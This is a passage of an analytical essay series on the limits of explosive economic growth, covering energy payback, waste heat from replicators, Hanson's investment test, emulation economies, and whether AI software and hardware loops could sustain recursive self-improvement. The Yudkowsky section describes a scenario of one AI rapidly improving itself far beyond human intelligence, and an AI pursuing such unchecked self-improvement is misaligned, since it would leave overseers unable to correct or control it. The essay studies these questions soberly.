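The series then considers more advanced technology, starting with energy, the sector that limits growth most. Without the overheads of human workers, current methods allow a growth rate of at most 1.15 a year, or a doubling in about seven months. If solar panels replace fossil fuels, the limit falls to 0.48, and a doubling takes 17 months. Free energy would raise the 1.15 limit only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then be the slowest things to reproduce.

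The energy payback time of a power system is the time it takes to generate the energy used to build it, which is around a year for present systems. This time limits how fast an economy can grow, so Binder, with help from Claude, designed a solar power system that could be reproduced quickly. The panel is a thin plastic sheet containing two light-absorbing layers. Robots would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. It would last only a year, but by then the economy would have grown so much that the old panels would hardly matter. Each square metre would weigh about 100 grams and take about 4 million joules to make. It would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, giving an energy payback time of 28 hours.

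Batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines raise the payback time to about ten days. When the calculation includes the factories that make all this equipment and the time it takes to build them, energy output can double in 16 days at best. The shortest doubling time ranges from 9 to 23 days across several versions, with and without batteries and long power lines. These limits are for the energy sector alone, and chips or robots may well be slower. The system exists only as a design, and one catalyst that the batteries need has so far worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year.

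Nanotechnology wouldn't remove most of these requirements. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, and making its materials means forming and breaking bonds of similar strength. Building a battery therefore usually takes more energy than it can hold. The iron-air batteries in this design take 3.8 joules to make for every joule they can hold, even though their main ingredient is ordinary iron ore. Placing the atoms precisely doesn't make the bonds stronger. Power lines have a similar problem, because a conductor that carries a given current with small losses needs a certain amount of metal per kilometre. An economy of nanofactories that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still take weeks to double.

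If the factories used solar power where it was generated, and only in daylight, they would need no batteries or power lines, and the thickness of the panels would limit how fast they could double. Energy requirements would then not rule out doubling times of several days. Algae live roughly this way, and the fastest double every couple of hours in good conditions, but they can't do industrial work such as making steel.

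Drexler's doubling time of 10,000 seconds makes sense for a factory that draws on an existing power supply, but it looks close to impossible for one that must build its own. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, assumed that replicators would use about 100 million joules for each kilogram of material they transformed. At that rate, a one-kilogram factory that copied itself in 10,000 seconds would need 10 kilowatts, or 250 square metres of solar panel at 40 watts per square metre. If the kilogram had to include the panel, the whole machine would average about a micrometre in thickness, and the light-absorbing layer alone needs a few tenths of a micrometre.

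### Waste heat

Freitas's paper is about ecophagy, in which runaway replicators would turn the living world into copies of themselves. He calculated that the smallest plausible replicator might copy itself in about 100 seconds and could in theory consume the biosphere in about 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of such machines would give off about a megawatt of heat. Replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Freitas found this reassuring because faster replicators would give off enough heat to be noticed.

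The same heat would limit peaceful factories. Converting 10¹⁵ kilograms at 100 million joules each takes 10²³ joules, more than the energy in the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas. In the six-day calculation at the start of this section, the last doubling would release half of that in under three hours, about 25 times the rate at which sunlight delivers energy to the Earth. Factories limited to 5% of the sunlight could double every 10,000 seconds for less than five days, until they weighed 10¹² kilograms in total. Their output would then be constant, and they would take about four months to reach 10¹⁵ kilograms. Growth would have gone from exponential to linear because the energy supply was fixed, without any disaster or loss of technical skill.

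Critics found ways around some of Freitas's limits. Another message in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* suggested scattering the replicators around the world first so that no single place got too hot, and McCluskey noted that they could carry heat away from the advancing edge or leave most of the biomass unconverted. These ideas would help replicators built only to destroy things, but scattering doesn't reduce the total heat, and factories have to convert their material to make anything they can sell.

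Total energy use matters because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) quotes the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who calculated in the 1960s that at the growth rate of his day this heat would rival the energy coming from the sun in less than two hundred years. If energy use doubled every year, that would take about thirteen years. Freitas's slow replicators would release roughly 2×10¹⁵ watts, a hundred times humanity's present use, and an economy doubling every year would reach that level in less than seven years. Solar power eases this limit because the ground would have turned most of the same sunlight into heat anyway, but nuclear fusion would add new heat, however cheap it became. Moving the factories into space would avoid both limits on the Earth but cause new and probably longer delays.

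### Hanson's test

Long before these estimates, Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that a single new technology could make the economy grow explosively only if it greatly raised the return on the worst investment anyone makes.

The reasoning starts with savers. People prefer to have things now, and they expect to be richer later, so they lend only if the interest rate r satisfies

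r = p + a·g,

where p is how much they discount the future, about 3% a year, g is the growth of consumption per person and a measures their aversion to risk, which Hanson puts at about 1. At 2% growth, r is 5%. If consumption per person doubled every year, g would be 69% and r would be 72%. Nobody would then put money into anything that returned less. Very fast growth is therefore possible only when there are enough projects returning 72% to absorb nearly everything that people invest.

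A brilliant technology can't meet this condition if it has only a few uses. Investors fund its best uses first, and soon the best remaining project is an ordinary one. They also compete to be first, starting each project as soon as it looks barely worth doing, which removes much of the extra profit. Even a technology with very many uses runs into bottlenecks, because production also needs land, energy, skilled people, distribution and official approval. Hanson thought, for example, that making electricity nearly free to generate would do little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it.

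A nanofactory would have far broader uses than most inventions. Freitas (2006) imagined one in almost every household after twenty years, building any kind of consumer goods from a piped supply of simple gas. But manufacturing accounts for only about a tenth of US output, so if its products became free and nothing else changed, the same resources would yield only about 11% more. Nanofactories could also build houses, mining machines and solar panels. If they did a third of everything the economy does at no cost, which is a generous assumption, output would rise by half, but only once. The next investment would still need staff, land and a permit, and its return would be much the same as today.

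The economy in Binder's series passes the test. When it grows as fast as it can, every industry in it earns the same return, about 60% a year even after accounting for delays and more expensive mining. It does this without nanotechnology because its robots replace workers, the one input that people can't manufacture. Hanson's own forecast didn't depend on a single breakthrough either. He estimated that saving had risen from 13% of its possible maximum in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and that if the trend continued, the accumulated effect of all new technologies might bring very fast growth in about 2150.

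A nanofactory that still depended on human workers would probably barely change the growth rate. In an economy that had already automated its labour, it could shorten doubling times from months to weeks, or perhaps to days if it worked on site. Starting from present energy use, that economy could double about nine times before it was using 5% of the Earth's sunlight.

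## Whether faster or smarter minds would keep accelerating progress

An economy that has automated its labour can double quickly with today's methods, but its doubling time keeps shrinking only if someone keeps finding better methods. Nanotechnology might help to supply researchers in the form of enhanced people, emulations or machine intelligences on very dense computers. But a large increase in research is not by itself a feedback loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper about AI, counts systems as recursively self-improving only if each system helps to produce the next and the gains continue along the sequence. The same test is useful for people and emulations.

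### What smarter researchers would add

If enhancement worked far better than it has in any trial so far, a modest rise in average ability would produce many more exceptional people. About one person in 740 now has an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 15 points, about one in 44 would, or 17 times as many. Research productivity wouldn't necessarily rise as much, but a tenfold increase is at least conceivable.

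In the research equation, multiplying research effort by m eventually multiplies the level of technology by m^(1/3.1) if researchers don't duplicate one another's work (λ = 1) and β is 3.1, Bloom and colleagues' figure for the whole economy. A tenfold increase in research therefore eventually raises technology to about 2.1 times the level it would otherwise have reached, and a thousandfold increase raises it to about 9 times that level.

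Most of that gain comes early. Suppose research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year, close to its US average since the 1930s, so that technology improves by 1.3% a year. A tenfold jump in research effort raises that rate to 13% at first. The rate falls to about 3.2% after ten years and 1.9% after 25, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Eventually technology is about 58 years ahead of schedule and improving at the old pace. The thousandfold jump puts it about 173 years ahead.

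To avoid this slowdown, better technology would have to keep producing better researchers. With a β of 3.1, each doubling of technology makes the next doubling nearly nine times as hard, so each doubling would also have to make researchers nearly nine times as good at research. If their ability only doubled each time, progress would still slow down.

### Why the length of each round matters

Even very strong feedback can't produce hyperbolic growth if each round of enhancement takes some minimum time. Suppose every round multiplies research ability by m and takes T years. The doubling time is then

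T × ln 2 / ln m.

A child with enhanced genes might need 25 years to grow up and learn enough to design the next enhancement. If each round doubled ability, the doubling time would be 25 years. With a tenfold gain per round, the doubling time would be seven and a half years, and with a millionfold gain, about 15 months. Growth would be exponential in every case. If the gain per round rose from one round to the next, growth would be faster than exponential, but ability would still be finite at any date because only a finite number of rounds could have happened by then.

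Hyperbolic growth requires infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the first round took 25 years and each later one took 80% as long as the one before, they would all fit into 125 years. But rounds can keep getting shorter without fitting into any finite time. If the nth round took 25/n years (25, 12.5, 8.3, 6.25 and so on), the total would grow without limit.

For enhanced humans to keep accelerating progress, the time needed for growth, learning and medical trials would have to keep shrinking. Giving implants to adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but recipients would still have to learn to use them. Doctors would also need years to discover a slow side effect, such as a higher risk of dementia. Nanorobots could make surgery faster and measurements better, but they couldn't give someone ten years of experience in one year unless they also made the person's brain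 run faster. A brain that kept getting faster would eventually need to be something like an emulation.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Running an emulation a thousand times as fast as a person is another one-off gain. If it multiplied all research effort by a thousand, technology would again end up about nine times better in the long run.

Copying minds has a different effect because it lets factories produce workers. An economy could then duplicate its workers as well as its offices and factories. Greater output would again lead to a larger population, a link that Davidson thinks broke in about 1880. If only natural resources are fixed, hyperbolic growth then requires an r of just over 0.1.

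Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled, in the late 1990s, an economy in which machines intelligent enough to replace human workers, possibly emulations, count as labour alongside them. Output depends on labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. Nobody builds the machines while they cost more than people. Once they become competitive, investors build as many as they can employ profitably, and the number of workers no longer depends on births.

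His equation for output is

output = technology × labour^0.25 × other capital^0.5 × computers^0.02.

Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. Without machine intelligence, the economy in his model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With it, the economy grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Raising the three exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. If customers insist on human workers for some services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

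Hanson chose assumptions that make this growth exponential. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7. Technology also improves at fixed rates, however many machines work on it. Nearly all the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If they stopped falling, the machine economy in the same equation would grow at about 4.3%, the same rate as the original human one.

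Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, choosing its numbers to match the original 16-year doubling time. When the exponent for human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and the economy keeps accelerating. In this model, machines need to take over only about 4% of human labour's contribution to cause this. That is hard to believe, because computers have probably taken over at least that much since the 1990s without any such result. The model shows that copied minds could produce hyperbolic growth, but it is a poor guide to when they would.

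Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that emulations could have a large economic effect because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less. Owners could train a few emulations intensively and copy the best. He estimated the new growth rate from the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which he put at 60- to 250-fold. He wrote that the economy might double in "a week to a month", but dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.

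*The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about a society of emulations, describes an economy that doubles roughly every month. Most emulations are copies of fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people, and they typically think about a thousand times as fast as we do. Hanson expected this period to last only one or two calendar years, which the emulations would experience as a thousand years or more. Growth might be faster still afterward, but it is exponential for as long as the doubling time stays at a month.

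### Wages, chips and waiting

In Hanson's basic model, wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, because the number of machine workers grows faster than output. Many people couldn't live on their wages, although anyone who owned even a small share of the economy could become rich. Low wages don't stop growth in the model, since the owners keep investing. But governments might limit copying to protect people's incomes, which would make labour scarce again. Hanson thought that only severe, worldwide enforcement could prevent a black market in cheap machine workers. That may be true once machine workers are cheap, but the first emulations would need enormous data centres, which are easy to find and regulate.

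The supply of chips is also a problem. Hanson assumed that new machines are available instantly and never wear out. djbinder estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100 chips and runs at up to five times human speed. Twenty million H100s would therefore run a thousand emulations, which might do the work of 5,000 people. A workforce of a billion would need 200,000 times as many chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would take about ten years. Chips 10,000 times better would reduce the required growth to twentyfold, which would take two and a half years, but only if manufacturers could make them as fast as ordinary ones.

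Faster minds would also spend much more of their time waiting. An emulation running a thousand times as fast as a person would experience a one-day experiment as nearly three years.

### The software loop

AI developers can get more intelligence by writing better programs or by building better computers. Each can form a feedback loop, but only the hardware loop requires physical construction. In the software loop, AI systems improve AI programs on a fixed stock of computers.

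*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the software loop with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the programs become twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to need 1.5 times as many papers as the last, an infinite number of doublings takes eight months in total. But if each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress slows.

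The threshold is an r of 1, as for any research on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from fields in which researchers had measured both efficiency and the work needed to improve it. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the research equation to each estimate, assuming AI does all the research and needs only existing computers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
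|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. If the first doubling took a month, then at its estimate of 1.4 all the later doublings together would take less than half a year. But the estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and at the lower end progress would slow down. The estimate is also based on training efficiency, while their example depends on the efficiency of running a trained system.

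Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models fell on both sides of 1. They attributed this to poor data on the inputs and outputs of AI research. Forethought used an even wider range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, in its paper on how quick and big a software explosion would be. One reader complained that half the inputs to the paper's estimate of how much automation speeds up research came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The estimates are good reason to take the software loop seriously, but they don't establish that r is above 1.

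Progress could be fast even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. They think this may be similar to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined.

A fixed stock of computers would limit how many experiments AI researchers could run at once. Training a new system can also take months, and if that time stayed constant, growth would be slower than hyperbolic. The same would be true of human enhancement if the length of childhood stayed constant. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten experiments and training runs. They may be right, but developers have often used such savings to train more capable systems instead of finishing sooner.

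### Whether the loop is strong enough now

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI could already keep accelerating its own progress without more people or computers. In their simplest calculation, this requires

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

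All three quantities are elasticities, which compare percentage changes. Cunningham and colleagues took the returns to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They estimated the last quantity at 6.5 using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. For example, Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, raised its research productivity by 15%.

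The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that present feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. By the same method, engineers would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive to sustain one.

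At 9% per point, the three quantities multiply to about 0.56, which is below the threshold. If people and computers keep increasing at a steady rate, feedback of that strength makes algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, but growth remains exponential.

The conclusion also depends on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every part of AI development. If research effort still grew threefold, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% they calculated. But the true productivity gain is probably smaller than fourfold, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. The calculation is useful mainly because AI companies could replace its weakest numbers with measurements.

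Some evidence suggests that the feedback is strengthening. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and neither measured how much faster the whole research process had become.

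AI may also accelerate only the parts of research where computers can easily check the results. If training a system requires two processes and AI nearly eliminates the resources needed for one, the resources needed for the other still limit further improvement. Similarly, if a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, improving the program can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in temporary spurts because of such limits, and they think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in programming and mathematics than in everything the wider economy needs.

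Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the AI agents in these spurts to robots that help pick apples. So far, the agents have mostly picked the low-hanging apples, which stand for easy improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, started from a highly optimised version and made only small contributions. This test was harder than most AI research because people had already found the easy improvements, but AI models would have to pass tests like it repeatedly to keep accelerating their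 own development.

### The hardware loop

Better programs may also need better computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large AI systems, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. In an extreme version, new algorithms would stop helping once they were too advanced for the available computers, and the software loop would stall until someone supplied more hardware. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were building large systems, and they might look for different ones if their hardware stopped growing.

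Historically, hardware research has had excellent returns. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5 for computer chips. If AI did all the research into better chips, and its research effort grew in proportion to their performance, each doubling of performance would take about 57% as long as the one before. If the first took two years, the whole series of doublings would take less than five.

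The series would have to stop early, because components can't shrink below the size of atoms. Drexler's nanocomputers would be about 10,000 times as energy-efficient as today's chips, a gain of about 13 doublings. If Merkle's ideas about reversible computing work, another factor of 100 might follow. Progress from the hardware loop could therefore look hyperbolic for a few years and then end. Computers would be much better by then, but any further acceleration would have to come from software.

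The delays are longer too, since a new chip design takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build. The economic loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computers, is also slower than the software loop. Nanofactories might cut manufacturing time from months to days or hours, which could contribute as much to the loop as the nanocomputers' efficiency. But that would be another one-off reduction unless manufacturing times kept shrinking.

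### Yudkowsky against Hanson

How much these slow steps matter is one of the main issues in a long dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much extra intelligence an AI would get by reinvesting its gains in better algorithms or more computing power. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

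About 0.6% of the neutrons came from the slow decay of other atoms. Without them, each neutron would have produced only 0.9946 new ones and the reaction would have died out, so its growth had to wait for these delayed neutrons. If the fast neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows how a small, essential and slow part of a process can limit the speed of the whole process, though Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that gained enough from rewriting its own programs could keep improving without waiting for chip factories.

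Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If an AI's extra thinking produces only a logarithmic return, reinvesting that return hardly helps. For instance, with base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work return 3, and 1,003 units return only about 3.0013. If returns are about the same as in today's economy, AI gradually speeds up the economy. If they are much larger, one AI could quickly improve itself far beyond human intelligence, and then develop nanotechnology to build faster processors. Yudkowsky favoured the third outcome and attributed roughly the second to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description.

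Part of his evidence was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to produce. People also developed farming, science and computers without being able to use the gains to enlarge or redesign their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to improve itself in this way. This is a reasonable argument against extremely poor returns but weaker evidence for an explosion, because changes that were easy through natural selection may be hard for engineers, and an AI would soon go beyond the range of minds that evolution has produced.

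In a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson took the opposing view. He argued that even a great improvement in one part of a complicated system usually does little for the whole, and that most progress comes from many small improvements by people who build and use things. He thought it unlikely that one machine could make a series of major innovations in a week. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book, he asked what would let one small project find innovations so much faster than the rest of the world, which is also looking for them.

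AI's progress since then partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A few general training methods improved systems at many tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation better than Hanson's emphasis on small improvements to separate parts. But those methods needed huge quantities of chips and data, and several companies have stayed fairly close together, as Hanson would have expected. His 2008 guess that copying brains offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century now looks wrong. The central question remains open because no AI has done all of its own research.

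Growth would still be very fast in IEEE Spectrum's version of Hanson's future, since an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagree mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else, and whether it could keep advancing quickly without the rest of the economy.

### Delays that every kind of mind would face

The standard research equation probably overstates how useful large research workforces are. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours pointed out that it sets no hard limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even if λ is only 0.5, the equation implies that a million times more researchers would immediately make progress a thousand times as fast. But adding researchers won't shorten a trial that measures a treatment's effects over five years. Phil Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization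 constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, applies this concern to automated research, as its title indicates.

Parallel work helps when the tasks are independent. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if enough people contribute and share their results. However, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and researchers may have to wait for materials or new instruments.

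Suppose each improvement takes 11 months of thinking and one month of manufacturing and testing. If thinking becomes instantaneous, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to one, and progress becomes 12 times as fast. After that, faster minds make no difference. Smarter minds might still help by choosing better experiments, replacing some of them with simulations or getting a larger improvement from each cycle. But growth won't be hyperbolic unless the month of manufacturing and testing keeps shrinking too.

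AI software has the shortest delays of this kind because most of its experiments are computations, so it is the most likely of these loops to accelerate first. Without new hardware, though, it could still run short of computing power. The table compares the mechanisms. Every loop in it also needs its delays to keep shrinking.

| Mechanism | One-off gain or repeating loop | r needed for hyperbolic growth | Evidence so far |
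|---|---|---|---|
| One round of human enhancement | One-off gain | No value is enough | Small effects from drugs; no implant has made a healthy person more intelligent |
| Repeated enhancement | Loop with a minimum time per round | Above 1, if research ability rises in proportion to technology | r is about 1/3 for the whole economy; nobody has completed a round |
| Running emulations faster | One-off gain | No value is enough | No human emulation exists |
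| Copying emulations | Loop through output and investment | Above about 0.1, if only natural resources are fixed | Economy-wide r of 1/4 to 1/3 would pass; no human emulation exists |
| AI improving its software | Loop | Above 1 | Central estimates from 0.8 to 3.5, from Eth and Davidson; Cunningham and colleagues judge present feedback too weak but strengthening |
| AI improving computer chips | Loop until components reach physical limits | Above 1, with a fixed stock of chips | r of about 5, from research by people |
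| Switching to nanocomputers | One-off gain of about 10,000-fold | No value is enough | Calculations for designs |
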